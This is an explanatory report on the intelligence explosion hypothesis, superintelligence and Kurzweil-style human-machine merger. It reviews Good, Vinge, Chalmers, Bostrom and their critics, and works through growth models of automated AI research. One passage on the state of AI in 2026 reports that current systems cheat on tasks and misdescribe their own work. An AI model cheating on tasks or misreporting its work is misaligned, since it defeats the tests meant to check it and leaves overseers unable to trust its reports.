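# Intelligence Explosion, Superintelligence and Human-Machine Merger: Is This the Next Stage of AI?

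## What the claim says and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, that packs years of advances into months or less. Many people who expect one think it will end in superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Some also expect people to keep up with the machines by joining their minds to them, through brain implants or other means. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has done more than anyone to present all of this as one coming stage of history, which he calls "the Singularity".

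That expectation contains four claims:

1. AI systems take over the work of AI research.
2. The takeover makes AI progress speed up by itself.
3. The speed-up leads to superintelligence.
4. Human beings merge with machines in the same stage.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing. For example, a company's records can show how much of its research AI systems already do, but not whether an implant will ever make a healthy person cleverer.

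### How AI systems improve

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer gives the network text to predict or problems to solve, measures how well it did, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats. A single training run can now take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The trained network is called a model. Running a model, or inference, means giving it a task and letting it work out an answer, and a company can run many copies of one model at the same time. Training models, running them and testing new research ideas all use up computing power, or compute.

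A company can get more out of AI by adding compute, which requires chips, data centres and years of construction. It can also raise its algorithmic efficiency, so that it needs less compute to reach a given level of ability. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that better software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, nine months from now a company could train a model as able as today's with a quarter of the compute. Separately, if a model needs half as much compute to run, the company can run twice as many copies with the same compute.

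Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many of the newer benchmarks are for AI agents. An agent is a model that works toward a goal in a series of steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. For example, it might write code, run it, read the error message and try again. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It would be an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a capable human can.

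### How the claims come apart

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term. Such a loop may speed up, hold steady or fade. Chan and colleagues give the example of better computer chips, which run better tools for designing chips. That loop has run for decades without an explosion. They think AI may be different because AI systems could replace people in a growing share of the research, so that each software advance would speed up more of the work behind the next one. But ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and there may also be a bottleneck, an input that limits progress however much the other inputs grow. If these effects are strong enough, they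 will prevent an intelligence explosion even if AI can do all of AI research.

Much of the current debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, one that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods while the number of chips stays roughly fixed. The debate focuses on software because a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes longer because factories have to produce it. Some authors use "explosion" to mean growth to infinity in finite time, which is a far stronger claim than years of progress in months, and physical limits rule it out as a literal forecast.

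Merging with machines depends on a different science. It would be a form of enhancement, which means raising a human capacity above the normal healthy range rather than restoring a lost one. The usual candidates are brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain to a computer by reading its signals or sending it signals, and whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. Merging also raises a moral dispute that the other claims don't. Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Bio-conservatives hold that societies should refuse or ban some changes to human nature, even safe ones that people want.

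The claims depend little on one another. For example, an intelligence explosion could produce superintelligence without any human-machine merger. This would happen if, around 2030, a company's AI agents took over its research, made ten years' worth of progress in the next twelve months, and surpassed the best humans in nearly every field. Brain implants could still be in clinical trials, because patients would heal no faster than before and regulators would still want years of follow-up.

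Suppose AI research hits a bottleneck in the 2030s and the models level off at about the ability of a good professional. Surgeons and engineers still gradually improve brain-computer interfaces, and by 2080 tens of millions of healthy people use them to remember, calculate and talk to each other. Most people would call this a merger, even though no intelligence explosion came before it.

Superintelligence could also arrive at a steady pace. If AI systems did all the research, but the growing difficulty of new discoveries exactly canceled each gain in their ability, progress would continue at a constant rate. Chan and colleagues treat this case as the dividing line between progress that accelerates and progress that fades. Even at a constant rate, the systems might surpass everyone at almost everything after twenty or thirty years, and governments would have had that time to see it coming.

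An explosion might also stop short of superintelligence. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics or computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general. They also point out that any acceleration must eventually reach computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

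The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form in the 1960s. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that has held up well, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. In a passage that Salvaggio reprints, he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" in which human intelligence would be "left far behind". The passage does not mention humans merging with machines.

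The word "singularity" entered the discussion separately. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating toward "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later took up the word. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technical progress, but that the essence of the singularity was greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century. His own forecast was later, and he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

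Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up". The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain directly. He grouped the routes that start from people under "intelligence amplification" and thought this was very likely a much easier road than AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He used the term broadly, to include the internet and human-computer teams at chess tournaments, and counted even a PhD with a good workstation as a step. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a magazine version of the same essay, also considers direct links between brain and computer. He admits that he had hoped amplification would be clearly safer than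 AI but could not show that it was. He feared that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

Vinge treated these as alternatives, any one of which could bring on the Singularity without the others. Twelve years later, his lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), still listed the success of AI research, an internet that attains life and intelligence, and the amplification of human intelligence as separate "what if" questions.

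It was Kurzweil who fused them. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the one before to create the next:

| Epoch | What carries the information or intelligence |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs |
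| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human and machine intelligence combined |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy, saturated with intelligence |

In Kurzweil's scheme, the Singularity begins with Epoch Five, which he names after the merger of humans and machines instead of treating merger as one possible route to greater intelligence. Like Good, he also expects machines to improve their own designs, faster and faster, once they can engineer technology as humans do. The economist John Quiggin noted this combination in a 2005 review of the book, which he republished in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). He described the Singularity as arising from AI combined with biotechnology to re-engineer bodies and minds.

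Kurzweil connects the epochs through a "law of accelerating returns", under which technological evolution continues biological evolution and keeps speeding up. He estimates that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring some twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. His main evidence is a set of charts on which milestones, from the first life to the World Wide Web, come at ever shorter intervals. He answers the suspicion that he picked convenient milestones by combining fifteen lists from different compilers, which produce much the same line. But Theodore Modis, the physicist whose own clustering of those milestones Kurzweil reproduces, has argued that real growth follows an S-shaped curve and flattens out. Even a perfectly straight line could show only that something large is due soon, not that it will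 be a merger.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, and that the Singularity would come in 2045. He stands by both dates, according to a September news item, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

### What "next stage" asks for

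Calling something the next stage implies that events will happen in a particular order, not just that it could happen one day. Kurzweil told Big Think that Epoch Five first requires machine intelligence equal to our own and the nanotechnology to put it inside our bodies and brains. His 2006 magazine article in The Futurist, *Reinventing humanity*, predicted these developments in an order that suits the claim. The main breakthroughs in nanotechnology would come around 2025 and human-level AI in 2029. Robots the size of blood cells would begin linking brains to computers around 2030, well before machine intelligence vastly exceeded biological intelligence in the mid-2040s.

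That order has not held so far. AI has advanced very fast, but in September 2026 Chan and colleagues still listed atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might one day bring forward.

The next stage also has to come next, without a long period of something else first. If superhuman systems ran most of the economy for forty years before anyone could connect a brain to one, those forty years would be the next stage, and merger would belong to a later one. If a decade of AI progress fits into one year, a five-year clinical trial of an implant lasts through fifty years' worth of AI progress. Kurzweil's two ideas are therefore in tension, because a faster explosion makes it harder for merger to arrive in the same stage unless AI also speeds up the implants. Chan and colleagues mention that possibility in an endnote and call it speculative.

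Kurzweil sometimes makes the merger claim safe from all this by counting future machines as human. He writes that they "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will descend from human civilisation. On that reading, merger comes true whatever happens to the people now alive, so it is no longer much of a prediction. The claim worth testing is that living people can merge with machines.

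### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In 2023, the best systems could only manage tasks that take a few seconds. At Anthropic, a leading developer, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But the systems also cheat on tasks, misdescribe their own work and sometimes get stuck where an experienced researcher would not. Salvaggio, a sceptic, argues that the recent gains are concentrated in work whose results a computer can check automatically. He cites a study in which agents did badly when they had to design a research project themselves and recognise when an approach had failed. Progress at the leading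 companies has probably sped up, but as of September Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains were still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were likely getting close. No existing system is superintelligent in the general sense, and nobody has yet merged with AI in the way Kurzweil described.

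## The classic argument and its premises

People argued for an intelligence explosion decades before any AI system could help with research. They had almost no measurements to go on, so their case rests on reasoning about what a very intelligent designer could do. Good's argument comes down to three steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person.
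2. The machines it designed could design better ones in turn.
3. An intelligence explosion would follow, and nobody would need to invent anything else.

Step 1 is close to true by definition, but step 2 needs a supporting argument. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. The same applies to its successor. But Good's steps don't establish how big each improvement is. If each is much smaller than the last, the series could go on forever with little total improvement.

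In *The Singularity: A Reply*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) recounts a teacher's parody of the argument, which he heard at a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a "superteacher" surpasses all existing teachers at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits how much anyone can learn. Anyone who accepts Good's argument therefore needs a reason to think that designing AI is different.

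### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that sceptics would have to say which step they reject. He distinguishes human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence, which he places as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
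2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI above the human level soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI above the human level, there will be superintelligence soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is much more cautious than most forecasts. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would count, as would a worldwide ban on AI research or a lack of interest in building successors. Chalmers thought deliberate choices of this kind were the most likely defeaters. He did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion trivial.

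Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the evolution of intelligence might have been an extraordinary fluke, since anyone able to ask the question would live on a planet where the fluke had happened. Chalmers accepts that the case should therefore rest mainly on the argument from emulation. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. Sixteen years later, AI systems complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, which supports the premise better than either of his reasons did.

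Whether human-level AI leads to more intelligent AI depends on how people build it. Chalmers says it will if they use an "extendible" method, one that is easy to improve so as to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, as developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so this premise is also better supported than it was in 2010.

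### The proportionality premise

For the step from AI somewhat above the human level to AI far above it, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's argument also depends on a similar premise, which must hold at each round of improvement.

If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. If each gain is instead half the previous one, starting at 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, the total gain never reaches 22%, however many generations follow.

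Even full proportionality doesn't guarantee speed. At three months per generation, 49 generations take about twelve years, but at two years per generation they take almost a century. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats generation time as central to the question.

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with an example. He suggests that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of later generations. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent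 than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right. Chalmers himself wrote in 2012 that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was a little disappointed that none of his 26 commentators had focused on it.

It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) questions the common assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked on one scale. An AI system may excel at one kind of task and fail at another that looks obvious to people. Chalmers anticipated this worry and showed that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It requires only that some ability can be used to increase itself, as when better programmers write programs that program better still, and that other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, increase with it. This version is easier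 to apply to present AI, but it allows for programming ability to explode while, say, political judgement hardly improves.

### Bostrom's formula

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the same issue as a rate:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. At first people supply the effort, but Bostrom expects a "crossover" after which much of it comes from the AI. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary, explains that each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next.

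For example, suppose that an AI does all of its own design work and that its optimisation power equals its intelligence, which starts at 100 points. Recalcitrance starts at 10, so the AI initially gains 100 ÷ 10 = 10 points a year. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

| Intelligence reached | Yearly gain if recalcitrance halves with each doubling of intelligence | Yearly gain if recalcitrance stays at 10 | Yearly gain if recalcitrance doubles with each doubling of intelligence |
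|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points (10%) | 10 points (10%) | 10 points (10%) |
| 200 | 40 points (20%) | 20 points (10%) | 10 points (5%) |
| 400 | 160 points (40%) | 40 points (10%) | 10 points (2.5%) |

If recalcitrance falls in this way, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under ten years and, according to the formula, becomes infinite at ten. If recalcitrance stays the same, a thousandfold increase takes about seventy years. If it rises, the same increase takes about ten thousand years. All three cases start with the same AI improving at the same speed, so we can tell very little from the initial speed about whether an explosion is coming.

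Bostrom's worked example assumes that recalcitrance falls and that outsiders contribute a constant amount of effort, initially equal to the AI's own. In this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance comes largely from computer hardware. He reasons that if roughly constant effort doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, each unit of capacity must have become easier to add. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, because keeping chips improving at the same pace took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But recalcitrance still fell by Bostrom's definition. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years over that period, a roughly three-million-fold increase, so eighteen times the effort was adding about three million times as many transistors per year.

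Thorstad's other objection is stronger. Transistor counts don't measure intelligence, and a chip with a million times as many transistors doesn't do a million times as much research. To infer an intelligence explosion from the hardware record, Bostrom would need to show how extra computing power turns into extra design ability, which the record doesn't show.

### Whether the gains shrink

Thorstad argues more broadly against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He begins with the burden of proof. Sustained growth of that kind would be extraordinary, so its proponents must show more than that it is physically possible or that a few considerations favor it. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025) that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend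 than a strong one and, for AI safety, nearly as worrying. Their reply seems fair, since a ten- or twentyfold speed-up that lasted two years would fall far short of Bostrom's formula but still give governments very little time to respond.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond where the easy fish go first. For example, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He thinks this is a feature of research problems and that AI researchers would run into it too.

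Most people who model an explosion accept this. They reply that pharmaceutical companies had to pay for each extra scientist, and better drugs did not create more scientists, whereas better AI adds to the research effort. Effort and difficulty would then both rise, and the result would depend on which rose faster.

Thorstad also argues that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips increased 33-million-fold, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

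But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, and steady gains in rating mean exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers saw that his own argument faces the same difficulty, since it can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one. The measure that matters for an explosion is how much useful research a better system does, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings capture.

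Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck could slow the whole process and that physical limits must eventually end it. Defenders of the hypothesis can accept both points and still ask how capable AI would become before then.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, made a different objection in a 2017 essay. In the passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he observes that of the billions of human brains that have come and gone, none has on its own designed an intelligence greater than itself. He attributes this to intelligence depending on its situation. In the summary reprinted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, and the environment now limits it more than the brain does.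 If so, a better artificial brain would soon run into the limits of its surroundings.

The observation about lone brains is true but doesn't prove much. No lone brain has designed an airliner either, but teams of people have. AI companies also employ large teams, and their AI systems have access to much of what civilisation has written down. When other critics stressed the role of bodies and culture, Chalmers replied that engineers can give an AI those things too, for example by putting it in a robot among other intelligent systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that human brains work far better than those of other primates in a huge range of environments, including the Moon, for which evolution never prepared them. So brains differ in ways that matter across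 many situations, even if surroundings matter as well.

Part of Chollet's objection still holds, because improvement needs a test, and the test often comes from outside the system. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) develops this point. A program can get better at a game by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. A system that judges its work by its own changing standards may drift while its scores go up. Much of AI research has an outside test, such as whether a new method trains an equally good model with less compute. Choosing which problem to work on has no such quick test, so that part of the loop might improve more slowly.

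### Thinking faster and thinking better

An AI might become a better researcher by thinking better or by thinking the same thoughts faster. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, warns against treating these as the same. If a mind and its whole environment speed up equally, the mind notices no difference. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of thought. More thinking about the same evidence may eventually stop helping.

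Some tasks also have a ceiling. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy, and a player who knows it can't improve by thinking a million times faster. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer could work it out in full. Hutter also describes a general measure of intelligence, based on how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. This measure has a maximum that no real computer can reach. He doubts that humans are close to it but says he can't rule it out.

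Speed alone could still transform research. Chalmers treats the "speed explosion" as a separate argument, originating with the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and human-level AI systems take over designing them. After the first doubling, which takes two years, the designers think twice as fast, even if they are no cleverer. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the infinite series is complete within four years. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, calculate that an AI thinking a thousand times faster than people could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

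That calculation applies better to relativity than to most science, since Einstein needed few new experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel admit that greater intelligence may not speed up some experiments, and compare them to pregnancy, which nine women can't shorten to one month. Even software researchers have to wait for training runs. Hutter thought an explosion implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even with better algorithms, though he didn't estimate how far algorithms could still improve.

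Companies can also run more copies of the same AI, but extra copies don't always bring proportionate progress. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams may make the same discovery. In an online exchange about his paper with Davidson, Kirk-Giannini argued that copies of a talented researcher, whom he calls Ava, could retrain and come up with different ideas. His critic replied that a company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots.

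### Yudkowsky and Hanson on human evolution

In a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky used human evolution, an actual case of intelligence increasing, to argue for an intelligence explosion. Natural selection worked on our ancestors in the same slow way it works on every species, and it gave them brains a little over three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Humans went on to build cities and travel to the Moon, and Yudkowsky saw no sign of diminishing returns to intelligence in this history. He also noted that humans have never been able to redesign their own brains, so they have used their greater intelligence to improve only their tools and knowledge. An AI that could rewrite its own program would also use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent.

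The economist Robin Hanson answered that culture explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Humans could pass on what they learned, so useful ideas accumulated over thousands of generations, whereas each generation of chimpanzees largely had to start again. On this account, our achievements don't show how much a somewhat better brain can achieve by itself. Hanson also expected AI to improve through many small innovations spread across many organisations, as technology usually has, so he doubted that one project would leap far ahead of the others.

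Yudkowsky can reply that culture needs a brain able to absorb it, and that a chimpanzee raised among people still doesn't learn physics. Hanson's explanation may even help the case for fast AI progress, since AI systems can copy knowledge between them far more easily than people can teach it. But the evidence from evolution covers only the range from ape to human, so it can't show what happens beyond that. Thorstad found the same problem in the Turing example.

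The two men disagreed less about speed than their debate might suggest. In a passage that Hutter quotes, Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. If superhuman AI caused a similar jump, he thought the economy could double every month or even every week. Two earlier jumps are not enough to establish that a third is coming, however.

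### What follows from the argument

The classic argument shows that an intelligence explosion is possible. If AI can take over its own design and each gain leads to a large enough further gain, superintelligence follows unless something intervenes, and none of the objections shows that this can't happen. But we can't work out how large the gains would be by analyzing what "intelligence" means. That depends on the returns to research, that is, on whether each advance adds more to research ability than to the difficulty of the next one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find a similar condition for the whole economy, where growth becomes explosive only if the feedback from automated research and rising output outweighs diminishing returns.

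## When automated research speeds itself up

Economists have long asked whether new ideas come fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding them, because the answer affects how fast an economy can grow. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in productivity. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, it reads:

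**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

- A is the quality of AI software. If next year's methods need a third as much compute to train an equally good model, A has tripled.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is the amount of research labour, such as the number of full-time researchers.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they make it less than twice as fast.
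- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same researchers can improve the software by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the more labour each further percentage takes.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage by which the software improves in a given time:

**growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β**

The growth rate rises with research labour and falls with past progress. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At those values, a company with a fixed research staff would take about twice as long to double software quality each time. To keep a steady pace, it would need about 65% more researchers for each doubling. AI companies have so far kept up by hiring quickly.

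### The condition for acceleration

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, which no company has achieved yet. Better software then supplies more research labour, so labour no longer depends on hiring. Chan and colleagues assume that labour rises in proportion to software quality, so E = kA, where k is a constant.

This could happen because the software needs less compute to run, so each doubling of A doubles the number of copies. It could also happen because training becomes more efficient, which lets the company train a more capable model on the chips it already has. In that case, E doubles only if the gain in ability is worth as much as doubling the workforce, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

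Replacing E with kA in the growth rate gives (kA)^λ ÷ A^β, which simplifies to:

**growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)**

Here c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, so growth gets faster as the software improves. If λ equals β, the exponent is zero and growth continues at the same rate. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down.

Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and in the example it is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality creates a need for 65% more labour but supplies 100% more, and the surplus speeds up the next doubling. If r were 0.75, each doubling would create a need for about 150% more labour but supply only 100% more, so progress would slow down.

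Not all papers define r the same way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, uses it for 1 + λ − β, the full exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt once AI does the research. Ord's r and the ratio λ/β both have their threshold at 1, but they can differ a lot in size. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 for software, which gives a ratio of 1.25 but an r of only 1.08 by Ord's definition. With Chan and colleagues' values, both come to about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1.

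### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling under full automation takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. Since λ − β is 0.39, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

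The table compares this example with a steady case (r = 1) and a fading one (r = 0.75). The figures for those two cases are this report's own calculations, using the same formula with β kept at 1.01.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of first doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Length of fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Length of ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
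| Time for all nine doublings | 17 months | 3.4 years | 7.4 years |
| Pace of progress afterwards | More than ten times the starting pace | The starting pace | About a fifth of the starting pace |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as efficient in all three cases. So progress can continue even when r is below 1, and a fading loop could still change AI a great deal within a decade.

The starting pace is itself a guess. The example leaves out the possibility that progress might jump as soon as a company replaces a few thousand human researchers with a far larger AI workforce. But today's pace depends partly on companies adding chips every year, so progress might start more slowly if they stopped.

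The end of the example is even less certain. If the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months (own calculation). Ord writes that people in the field typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before that point, and it might do so even before the tenfold speed-up. The ninth doubling, for instance, would take about two weeks, but a single training run can now take three months.

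### A value of λ that looks too high

With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1: people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating (the "stepping on toes" effect). Chan and colleagues took their values from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which itself criticises earlier estimates of λ above 1 as unrealistic.

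*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that when research labour and its results both grow at steady percentage rates, the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from the data, but neither value can be estimated separately. Suppose a field's workforce and its software quality both double every year. Then λ must equal β, but the data fit equally well whether both are 0.5 or both are 2. At 0.5, extra researchers help little and ideas get harder to find slowly, while at 2, extra researchers help far more and ideas get harder to find much faster.

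The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ − β determines how quickly. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, β is about 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17 (own calculation).

With the values in *GATE*, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 95% as long as the last. A tenfold speed-up would need 42 doublings and more than six years, by which point the software would be about four trillion times as efficient (own calculation). Physical limits might well stop it first. An estimate of r slightly above 1 is therefore compatible with either a dramatic explosion or a speed-up so gradual that few people would call it an explosion.

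### Where the estimates come from

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results across a range of industries, products and firms. Effort was rising substantially almost everywhere, while progress per researcher was falling sharply. The eighteenfold increase in chip research that Thorstad cites against the singularity hypothesis comes from this paper.

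But ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion. The finding shows that β is above zero, whereas the condition for an explosion depends on whether β is larger than λ. For chips, the eighteenfold increase in research is about four doublings, while the three-million-fold growth in transistors per chip is more than 21. That gives an r of about 5 (own calculation), even though each doubling of transistors per chip took more research than the last. This r isn't directly comparable with the r for automated software research, because Bloom and colleagues measured spending on research, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour increases.

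The figures for the whole American economy suggest the opposite. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team assumed that λ is 1 and estimated β at about 3.1, which gives an r of only 0.32. At that value, steady productivity growth requires research effort to increase more than eightfold each time productivity doubles. Erdil and colleagues fitted their own model to the same data and got an r of about 0.25. They also could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. That seems very unlikely, but it shows how little we can learn from even 67 years of data.

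Software is a closer match for AI research, and the chess program Stockfish has unusually good records. Its developers track how strongly each version plays, so Erdil and colleagues could work out how much less computing each new version needed to reach a given strength. They estimated r at about 0.8, slightly too low for acceleration. Chess programs may not be typical of AI. A single change, adding neural networks in 2020, produced a sudden jump in Stockfish's efficiency.

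By 2025 researchers were asking whether advances in AI software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues cite Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's paper *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* for the idea that they could. Ord lists the paper among several recent attempts to model AI's self-improvement mathematically.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. They used the number of papers published in each field as a rough measure of research labour. They measured research results using existing estimates of how quickly each field's software had become more efficient. These estimates gave them only one average growth rate per field, so they started from deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β and updated them using the data.

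The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. For language models, there is a 90% probability that the true value lies between 1.07 and 3.21. The equivalent ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, which both include values at which progress would fade. All three ranges hold only if the model used to estimate r is right.

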